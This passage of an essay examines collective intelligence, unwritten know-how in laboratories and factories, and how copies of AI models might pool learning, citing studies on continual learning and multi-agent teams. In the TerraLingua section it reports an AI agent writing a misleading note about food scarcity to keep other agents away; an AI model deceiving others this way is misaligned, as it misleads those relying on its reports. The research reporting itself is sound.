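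The average intelligence of the members and the intelligence of the smartest member each predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported a very different result. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. Woolley was one of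 the researchers, so the 2021 paper isn't an independent check on her earlier work, but it uses far more data than Bates and Gupta had.

The disagreement may partly reflect who took part. If every group consists of people with similar IQs, then IQ can't explain much of the difference between groups, however useful it is. Ten groups of chess grandmasters might differ mainly in how well they cooperate, but any of them would still beat a group of beginners. So even if Riedl and colleagues are right, their result doesn't show that better teamwork would raise performance more than cleverer members would. Differences in organisation should likewise be easy to see among teams of copies of one AI model, because the members' training is identical.

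### When one system knows many fields

People divide intellectual work mostly because they learn slowly. A surgeon who also trained as a chemist and a tax lawyer would have little of her career left. A language model can learn something about all three fields in one training run, and its developer can spread the cost over every copy that runs afterwards. In Jones's terms, Q is much larger for a machine, and new copies start with what the model has already learned.

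Becker and Murphy's model then predicts smaller teams. If dividing the tasks more finely doesn't raise B at all, and coordination costs grow with team size, the best team size is one. Current models are not quite at that limit, because further training on a narrow task can still improve them. But the example of the economist with a law degree suggests that a system that knows both fields can notice when a legal rule undermines an economic argument, without two specialists first having to find out that they should talk.

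Hierarchies may survive for a different reason. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a firm could use a small model for the common problems and pass the others to a large one, as in Garicano's account. The large model might be able to solve the common problems too, and would specialise in hard ones only because it costs more to run. The small model would still have to recognise which problems to pass on.

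A model that has learned a great deal also can't consider all of it at once. It works with a limited amount of text at a time, and during a long task it may overlook something it would get right if asked directly. Splitting the task among copies of the model can help, even if they all have the same knowledge, because a copy that only checks another's calculations has less to keep track of. Experiments on teams of AI agents can test whether this benefit outweighs the effort of explaining the work to another copy.

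The other reason to divide work is to finish sooner. Brooks's point about pregnancies and software applies to machines as well, since some steps can't begin until others end. Suppose a project takes one copy 1,000 hours, of which 200 consist of steps that must follow one another. The other 800 can be shared equally among n copies. If each pair of copies also uses up a tenth of an hour of computing time on communication, and all copies share that load, the project takes

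200 + 800/n + 0.05(n − 1) hours

Ten copies finish in about 280 hours and a hundred in about 213. A thousand copies need about 251 hours, because the extra copies add more communication time than they save. No number of copies can finish in under 200 hours.

A single copy that runs ten times faster would finish in 100 hours, because it also speeds up the steps that must happen in order. The *Superintelligence* reading group pointed out this advantage of speed over numbers, but it holds only if those steps consist of thinking. If 150 of the 200 hours are spent waiting for a chemical reaction, the fast copy needs 235 hours, 150 for the reaction and 85 for everything else, which is slightly longer than a hundred ordinary copies would take.

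## Knowledge that is not written down

The example at the end of the last section assumes that a new copy can start work as soon as someone has explained its share of the project, but often nobody could explain it fully. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't tell a beginner how they stay upright. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but haven't written down, and often can't. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of its opposite, explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy in documents or files. An organisation's *institutional knowledge* combines both kinds, and includes written records, routines, roles and whatever experienced members remember.

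If a laboratory or factory depends on things that nobody recorded, an AI model could know every textbook and still be a beginner there.

### The laser that didn't work on paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser called the TEA laser. It wasn't expensive or especially large, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) traced how the know-how reached seven British laboratories. About thirteen papers citing the original article came out every quarter, yet nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In two cases, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser,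 and both failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out. The laser needed a short wire between the upper electrode and a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, because current can't build up quickly enough in a long wire. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long a wire should be, so people who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser didn't work. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

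This knowledge can be stated in one sentence once somebody knows that it matters. The laboratories that supplied the know-how often didn't know that it mattered, and one scientist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Sometimes they also passed on requirements that didn't matter. One laboratory was told to shape its electrodes according to a set of equations, apparently with great precision, and found this impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

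Some of the knowledge was missing because competitors withheld it. They answered a visitor's questions but didn't mention anything he hadn't thought to ask about. One scientist said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Collins admits that the laser is an unusually good case for his argument, because the field was new and the skills were visible in the equipment. He also accepts that someone could reinvent the device without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so strong groups could evidently work out much for themselves.

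Western researchers did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire until 1999, some twenty years after the Russians made them. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### When the people who know retire

If know-how exists only in people, it can disappear with them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design work stopped and nobody learned from the present designers, building nuclear weapons again would partly mean reinventing them. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they cite the Soviet Union as evidence. A spy supplied a detailed description of the American design in 1945, and Soviet physicists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support. They needed four years,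 slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on it.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of missing tacit knowledge from the effects of other shortages. The Soviet Union, for example, had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Both countries also succeeded in the end, so the unwritten part of the work delayed them by years at most.

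The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads. The government decided in the early 1990s to stop making it and dismantle the plant, then needed more to refurbish the W76 warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) considered an easier substitute in 2000. It dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An NNSA review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that this kind of assumption is often wrong.

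In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches from its new plant. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

People disagree about how much of this was due to lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the NNSA's account, which quotes a GAO statement that few records existed and almost all the experts had retired or left. The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank but conceded that the retirements had made it harder to start again. In another post, the Center argued that the GAO report showed terrible management but no lack of expertise.

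The report contains evidence for that. The new plant opened about a year late, almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, and the NNSA did less practice work in its pilot plant than it had planned. But the agency needed the practice because it had to relearn the process. GAO found that the NNSA had recognised from the start that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities. Better managers would have allowed more time for relearning, and might have finished on schedule.

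The agency did relearn how to make Fogbank. By its own account, it was producing usable material again from spring 2008, about a year after it discovered the problem, and the new material was at least as good as the old. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* cites an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". NukeWatch, which looks forward to disarmament, sees the recovery as proof that the agency only had to give the work some priority. That seems to understate a $69 million problem, but the knowledge was clearly recoverable.

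American weapons laboratories had worried about such losses for years. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on their Knowledge Preservation Project, in which scientists wrote down what they knew. A 2026 magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory still describes preserving knowledge as a task in its own right. As with the laser, the people making the record have to guess which details their successors will need.

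### Learning by making things, and forgetting

Factories pick up much of their unwritten knowledge simply by producing. Workers find better ways to hold a part, and managers find out which deliveries tend to be late. Economists describe the result with a *learning curve*, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share r each time total output to date doubles:

C(n) = C(1) × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit. If r is 20% and a shipyard's first ship takes a million hours of labour, the second takes 800,000 hours and the fourth 640,000. The 64th, after six doublings, takes about 262,000. The yard has to build 64 more ships to save another 20%, so the gains slow unless output keeps growing.

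The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in very large numbers to a standard design during the Second World War. The labour needed per ship fell steeply, and economists long attributed nearly all of this fall to learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson found that the yards had also been adding equipment, which explained around half of the improvement that others had credited to experience. A smaller part of the gain came from lower quality, and a number of hulls cracked.

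If half of each proportional fall in hours came from new equipment, learning alone would save about 11% each time the number of ships built doubled. The 64th ship would then take about 512,000 hours, so learning would still have cut the labour per ship by about half, rather than three-quarters.

The formula also assumes that a factory keeps all the experience it gains. In *Learning and Forgetting*, published in 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard tested this on Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the labour needed per aircraft rose again, which can't happen on an ordinary learning curve. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its experience each month, or nearly 39% a year. Lay-offs and staff turnover are the most likely reasons. He also allowed for a later version of the aircraft, for which the old experience was only partly useful.

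His model has the same form as the earlier formula for a culture's stock of know-how. With E for experience, measured in aircraft, and q for the number built each month:

E(next month) = 0.96E + q

At a steady rate of production, E settles at 25q. A factory that builds two aircraft a month ends up with the experience of 50 aircraft, however many it has built in total. If it cuts output to one a month, its experience gradually falls to 25 aircraft and, if r is 20%, the labour per aircraft rises by a quarter. As in that formula, keeping know-how matters more than adding to it. Here, a small percentage change in the rate at which know-how is kept affects experience about 24 times as much as the same percentage change in the rate at which it is added.

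### The same looms with better management

Learning curves combine the effects of experience, equipment and organisation. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues isolated the effect of organisation in *Does Management Matter?*, a 2013 experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai. Randomly chosen plants received several months of free advice from a consulting firm, while other plants received only a short assessment of their problems. The consultants introduced ordinary practices, such as recording defects every day, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks. Productivity in the plants that received the full advice rose by about 17% in the first year.

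The plants that got the advice were chosen at random, so this is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of well-run and badly run firms. The main comparison included only 20 plants, and the result might not carry over to firms that are already well managed. But it shows that changing how people work together can raise output a good deal without replacing them or their machines.

The practices had been common in other countries for decades, and any owner could have read about them. But some owners hadn't heard of them, and others didn't believe they would be profitable. So a written method may be of little use until someone who understands it adapts it to a particular factory and persuades people there to follow it. When the researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices, and a change of manager was one of the main reasons people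 gave. Like Lockheed, the firms lost part of what they knew when people left, even though these practices were easy to write down.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can help people with practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The participants received safety training but no other instruction. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

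| Share of participants who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, forecast beforehand | 27% | 12% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record made the forecasts, and both groups of novices did much worse than predicted. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success far less likely or more than doubling its likelihood.

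Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. People with AI also got further on average. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier. The most likely reading is that AI help has a modest benefit, but there may be none.

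Many people would take this as a sign that laboratory skill is tacit and chatbots can't teach it, and some of the evidence fits. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a flask without contaminating it. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

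The individual tasks don't fit that reading so well. Growing cells depends on clean technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, so the researchers expected it to be one of the hard tasks. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher. AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials and novices couldn't tell, even though that knowledge is largely written down.

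Newer models may not have this problem. The models in the trial were more than a year old by October 2026, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The participants may also have used the models badly, although those who used them more did no better at growing cells. The trial measured what novices can do with AI advice. An experienced scientist with such advice, or an AI system that controls laboratory equipment itself, may get very different results.

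YouTube videos also complicate the definition of tacit knowledge. Anyone can copy a video and learn from it without meeting the person who made it, even though it isn't a set of instructions in words or symbols. So an AI system that learns from video may pick up some of what is tacit for a reader, but it would still miss how the equipment feels and anything that happened off camera.

### How much of this holds AI back

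The case for expecting long delays is strongest where the work is physical or local. An AI system can't infer from the published articles that a wire has to be short if none of them mentions it. Someone has to build the laser, see it fail and try something else. A hospital or factory has many facts that apply nowhere else, such as which machine overheats in summer, and general training won't supply them. If AI has to learn these from people, it will depend on their time and willingness to help, as the British laboratories did. One of the laser's inventors spent so much time travelling to explain it that his own programme stopped for a year.

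But able newcomers usually managed to reproduce the work. Fixing Fogbank took about a year once the problem was clear, the Soviet bomb took four years, and the sapphire measurements were eventually repeated. These cases are a biased sample, because they concern things that somebody badly wanted to reproduce. Useful skills that nobody managed to revive, or even noticed were missing, don't produce case studies. The newcomers also all had hands, colleagues and working laboratories. Still, where AI systems can run their own experiments, these cases suggest that missing unwritten knowledge would more often cause delays of months or years than permanent barriers.

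AI could also reduce how much knowledge stays unwritten. A human engineer rarely records every attempt, but software can store every command an AI agent gives and every result. A factory that builds one aircraft a month for 200 months and forgets as fast as Lockheed did would end with the experience of 25 aircraft. If complete logs let an AI-run factory keep all of its experience, it would end with the experience of 200, or three more doublings. If labour cost per aircraft falls by 20% with each doubling, the AI-run factory's would be about half as high.

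That is the most favourable case, since a log preserves only what the system could observe. A record of the first TEA laser that listed every part but not the length of the wire would have been useless to a newcomer. If the record had included the length, the newcomer could have copied the laser without knowing why it worked, as long as nothing else had to change. A log also doesn't help if nobody can find the relevant line, or if the AI system that reads it can't turn it into a lasting skill.

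The human part of the work may stay unrecorded for longer. An AI system that takes over a firm's purchasing will have the old invoices, but perhaps no record of why one buyer never ordered from the cheapest supplier. The buyer may not want to explain, especially if she expects the system to replace her. The laser builders withheld information from rivals for much the same reason, and more capable AI wouldn't have changed that.

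## How copies of an AI can share what they learn

When an experienced buyer retires, her successor may need years to learn what she knew. Copies of an AI system that had learned her job could start work at ten other firms the same afternoon, as long as a computer could copy what the system had learned. Some of that may be in the model's weights and some in notes the system keeps. The rest may exist only in the text the system is currently working with, which disappears when the task ends.

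### From copied weights to plain messages

Copying the weights transfers everything the model learned in training, including skills that nobody could put into words. Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer could give one copy many lifetimes of simulated practice in a specialty, run large numbers of copies of it, and halt them when demand falls. But copying replaces one set of weights with another, so it doesn't combine what two copies have learned separately. If one copy has learned Portuguese and another has learned bookkeeping, copying the first over the second erases the bookkeeping.

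Developers can combine what copies learn by averaging their training updates. Suppose n copies start with the same weights θ and work through different examples. Copy i calculates an update gᵢ, which shows how changing each weight would affect its errors. All the copies then make the same change, where η sets the size of the step:

θ(new) = θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

When copies average their updates, each one learns from all the examples, although it saw only a fraction of them. Developers already train large models this way, but the copies have to stay nearly identical. If two copies learn separately for a long time, they may solve the same problem in incompatible ways, and the average of two good solutions can be a bad one, just as the average of two routes around a lake can run through the water. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand comes across a dangerous fault,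 its update counts for only a thousandth of the average.

A new model can also train on an older model's answers, a method called distillation. This works even if the two models differ in size and design. But the new model learns only what the answers show, including the mistakes, and it may miss rare knowledge. If a fact comes up once in a million answers on average, there is about a 37% chance that a training set of a million answers won't contain it.

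Shared files are easier to use across different systems, because people and any model that can read text can use them. But Genewein and colleagues caution that records of someone else's actions may leave out information a learner needs. For example, suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong, and the records don't mention how they looked. An AI system that learns from those records will overestimate how well the drug works.

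Plain messages need the least preparation, but they contain only what the sender thinks to mention, which was the problem with the laser. They also have no lasting effect unless the receiver saves them.

### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that digital systems can exchange far more bits per second than people can. Thousands of copies of a model can read different parts of the internet and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. People's brains are wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to another, and people have to rely on language instead.

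A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 gigabits, or 400 billion bits, a second can send it in

(16 × 10¹²)/(400 × 10⁹) = 40 seconds

Human speech carries roughly 39 bits a second, so speaking the same number of bits would take

(16 × 10¹²)/39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

This comparison is correct about the number of bits but misleading about how much knowledge they carry. Someone who listens to speech for four hours a day over twenty years hears about 4 billion bits, one four-thousandth of the model's size, and may learn a profession that way. A short sentence can teach her a lot because she already knows so much. But much of a model's file holds knowledge that a copy of the same model would already have, such as grammar and geography.

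A few changes to a model's weights can also matter far more than the rest. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a test of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model probably had much of the necessary ability already, so a small correction could improve its score a lot.

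The same link could deliver all twenty years of speech in about a hundredth of a second. The receiving system would still have to learn from it, which could take far longer. Machines can therefore move knowledge easily, but finding out which parts are worth moving may be as hard for them as it is for people.

Being able to communicate only a little at a time may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues discuss N. Lawrence's argument that this limit forces humans to form compact, general ideas. Machines that exchange everything may never need to form such ideas. Training on human text seems to give them at least some, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

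### A firm made of copies

Several writers have argued that cheap copying would remove most of what holds back large organisations. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that groups of related software copies of human brains could be willing to sacrifice individual members for the good of the group, and that competition would favour such groups. In a 2019 post about economies of scale, Wei Dai applies similar reasoning to companies. Firms stop growing partly because people inside them want different things, so managers have to monitor staff, and staff hide bad news. Dai argues that if every worker were an AI system serving the same chief executive, most of these costs would disappear and companies could become much larger.

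Becker and Murphy's model shows how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, output per person was 10√n − (n − 1), and the best team had 25 members. If coordination cost a tenth as much, this would become

10√n − 0.1(n − 1)

The best team would then have 2,500 members, and each would produce about 250 units instead of 26. But this assumes that larger teams still gain as much from specialising, which may not hold for copies of a model that already has the skills of every trade. Dai's argument also covers only the losses from conflicting aims, and copies with the same aims can still miscommunicate or do the same work twice.

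Patel's 2025 essay on fully automated firms puts more weight on know-how. A successful company can't copy its best managers, and it may lose what made it successful when they leave. In his interview with Henrich, Patel imagined copying the SpaceX team a thousand times. If SpaceX's staff were AI systems, its owners would have the whole company in digital form and could copy even its ways of making decisions, without having to know which of them made it successful.

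Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain, though he said he had no strong opinions on how these firms would turn out. He said new ideas often come from chance meetings, and pointed to a study of Silicon Valley in which companies were more likely to cite one another's patents when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Patel replied that AI systems could in effect meet everybody at once. Henrich also worried that an exact copy of a successful firm might not work ten years later, when everything around it had changed.

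Henrich's other example was the western European branch of the medieval Church, which he thinks turned large families into small ones and changed how whole societies worked. He wasn't sure an AI would have thought of that. I don't find this convincing as a point about AI specifically, since by his own account no person planned the result either. But the example does show a gap in the automated-firm argument, because somebody has to find a good way of organising work before anyone can copy it.

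### Learning after training ends

These arguments also assume that an AI system gains lasting skills from its work after training ends. This ability, called *continual learning*, was still weak in late 2026. One reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as losing ability on old tasks while learning new ones. The same weights hold many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another.

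According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), training a model on examples it didn't produce itself tends to move it far from its earlier behaviour and cause more forgetting. Models forget less when they learn from their own attempts, for instance when a checker rewards correct answers.

Most working systems avoid the problem by writing notes instead of changing the weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, an agent saved lessons from the results of its work and from later corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could look up documents but didn't learn from experience. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

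The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how far such systems get in professional work. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a fault, repairs it, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. Systems can keep notes throughout, but their weights don't change. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, with feedback and a second attempt whenever it failed a level.

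Those figures are weaker evidence against continual learning than they seem. To pass a level, a system has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which has about 27 items on average. A system that gets each item right 99% of the time would still fail about a quarter of the levels. Failing one level also counts as failing all the later ones. Opus 5 passed the second level in 66% of the tasks where it had passed the first. The equivalent figures for the third, fourth and fifth levels were 69%, 85% and 70%, so it didn't get steadily worse as a task went on. But the tasks in which it reached the later levels were probably easier, so this doesn't show learning either. Measuring the value of memory from earlier tasks would require a comparison in which the system's notes are wiped before each new task, as the test's designers point out.

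They did compare six models in two *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its notes. With feedback, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in one harness and 16.8% in the other. The harnesses may differ in more than memory, but the comparison shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its performance.

Notes also take up space in the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. Suppose a thousand copies each write a 500-word report every day. Together they produce half a million words a day, so a model that could hold a million words would run out of room after two days. The copies could instead read summaries or search for the reports they need, but then a person or a program has to decide what is important.

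Researchers are trying to move recent experience into the weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) write that existing models can't do this effectively, and propose a two-phase method. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains how it works. While in use, the model holds new information in short-term memory. During "sleep" it stops taking input, moves that information into previously unused weights, and then rehearses on examples it has generated and filtered. In one test it learned to translate one new language after another with almost no loss in the earlier ones. The maths tests used a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the method may be harder to use in a large commercial system.

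An experiment in which a model edited its own weights shows that this way of learning is still at an early stage. The Rio Times reports that the best edit raised accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the improvements didn't build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

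Better continual learning would create a new difficulty for the automated firm, because the more each copy learned by itself, the harder the copies would be to combine. If a thousand copies each learned from their own jobs, they would soon differ so much that the firm could no longer safely average their weights. It could collect their records and train one central model every night, but that model would be limited by what the records contained.

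### Checking one another's work

Identical copies share what they learn more easily, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same blind spot accounts for half of each checker's misses, at least 5% of errors will get past them, no matter how many copies the firm adds. In Henrich's skill model, too, extra learners help only if they differ.

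*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) tested whether a mixed group of models could build up knowledge by checking one another. The system, POLIS, used four small language models with about 1 to 4 billion weights each. In each round, the models separately solved newly generated maths problems. A solution survived only if all the other models accepted it. The models then ranked the surviving solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best went into a shared memory. Once 1,024 solutions had built up, each model trained on them.

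Average scores on four tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Zhuang then removed parts of the method one at a time. The starting figure in this table is the average of the four models' original scores.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 41.5% |
| Full method | 54.8% |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without ranking the solutions | 47.8% |
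| Without updating the weights | 45.5% |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8% |

Sharing without checking left the models worse than when they started, presumably because they trained on one another's mistakes. Leaving the weights unchanged also removed most of the gain, so a shared memory was a poor substitute for training in this experiment.

The group accounted for only part of the improvement. Zhuang compared POLIS with several methods that train a model without a group. The best of these produced 43% to 82% of the gain that the same model made in POLIS. The remaining 18% to 57% is an estimate of what the group added, but some of it may come from the extra computation POLIS uses for checking.

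Mixed groups improved faster than more uniform ones and levelled off at a higher score. The weakest models gained the most, and the strongest didn't get worse. These results fit the idea that different models catch different errors. However, they come from one researcher's study of small models on problems with definite answers. Models can check each other's calculations fairly well, but they may all be wrong about whether a new drug will work.

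### Notes that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, looked at how AI agents accumulate knowledge without a teacher or a test to pass. Twenty agents started on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food to stay alive. They could talk to their neighbours, give or steal energy, and produce offspring. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps but could leave written notes that others could read, change or destroy. All ran on the same language model, whose weights never changed, so most of what passed between generations had to go through messages and notes.

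The notes built on one another. In one run, early greetings and offers of help led to a project for sharing energy, then to a formal protocol and a detailed plan. A separate AI model traced which notes had drawn on earlier ones. In the main version, the longest chain in each run averaged 175 notes. Chains stayed short when agents could write notes but couldn't read them.

The researchers changed one or two conditions at a time and ran each version five times, for at most 3,000 steps.

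| Version | Average length of run, in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can't read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

Agents that were told to be creative wrote plenty of notes but neglected to look for food, and their populations soon died out. Giving agents a longer memory also shortened the runs, perhaps because the 32-billion-weight model couldn't handle the extra text well. A stronger model might benefit from the longer memory.

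With plentiful food, the longest chains were only 102 notes deep, which the researchers took as a sign that agents rarely built on earlier work. But those populations survived only a quarter as long as those in the main version, and their chains grew more than twice as fast per step, so early extinction may explain much of the difference in depth.

The agents all ran on the same model but didn't always have the same aims. One left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning showed that the note was meant to keep others away. Such behaviour was rare, and the researchers had given each agent its own personality and energy supply, which a firm would have little reason to do. Still, it is evidence against assuming that copies will automatically share aims.

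The populations that couldn't read notes survived the longest, and *TerraLingua* suggests this is because their agents had less to think about. These agents were also the most aggressive and the least generous, so the notes seem to have helped agents cooperate without helping their populations last. A growing stock of notes is therefore weak evidence that a group of AI agents is becoming more capable. In *TerraLingua*, nobody tested whether a note was true or useful before others built on it, whereas POLIS made progress only when the models checked each solution first.

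## When a team of AI agents beats a single agent

POLIS and *TerraLingua* tested whether groups of models can build up knowledge over many rounds. Firms that use AI agents often face the simpler question of whether to use one agent or several for a single job with a fixed amount of computation. Comparing the two is a version of the test for the binding limit, in which the model stays the same and only the organisation changes.

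Many reported successes of AI teams don't show whether coordination helps, because the team also used more computation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's research tool, which coordinates several copies of Claude. On Anthropic's own test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent running Claude Opus 4, but it also used 3.75 times as many *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A single agent might also have improved if it had used that many tokens.

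### Six tasks and five ways to organise

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to vary only how the agents were organised. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

One arrangement was a single agent. In an *independent* team, agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a coordinating agent divided up the task, checked the results and combined them. In a *decentralised* team, agents debated with one another. A *hybrid* team had a coordinator, but the other agents also sent some messages directly to each other. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower the success rates of two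 kinds of team were, relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

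Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

A financial question often splits into parts that don't depend on one another. In a centralised team, one agent could read a company's filings while another looked for regulatory news and a third assessed its operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and didn't get far with any of them. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything useful. The agents' messages used computation that the team needed for planning.

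Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when a single agent already does well. In their fitted model, leaving out a smaller term, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

where b is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative once b exceeds about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. An agent that already solves most problems leaves a team little to add, but the team still has to pay for coordination.

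This seems reasonable, but there is little reason to trust the exact figure. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. OpenAI's models succeeded at 46.5% of the financial tasks on their own, just above the threshold, yet centralised teams still raised this to 79%. The second number was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for correlation between results on the same task. They say the effect still holds under this stricter test, but the term that remains significant is the single agent's score itself, which mainly shows that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The software and command-line tasks provide better support. The 45% rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, though each result is based on only 20 problems.

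### What checking is worth

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Over all six tasks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%. So independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and having a coordinator removed nearly all of the difference.

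That is still a substantial benefit from checking, and it fits Zhuang's finding that models did worse when they shared solutions without checking them. But the independent teams in this study did unusually little checking, since nobody compared their members' answers. A simple vote might have prevented some of the errors without a coordinator.

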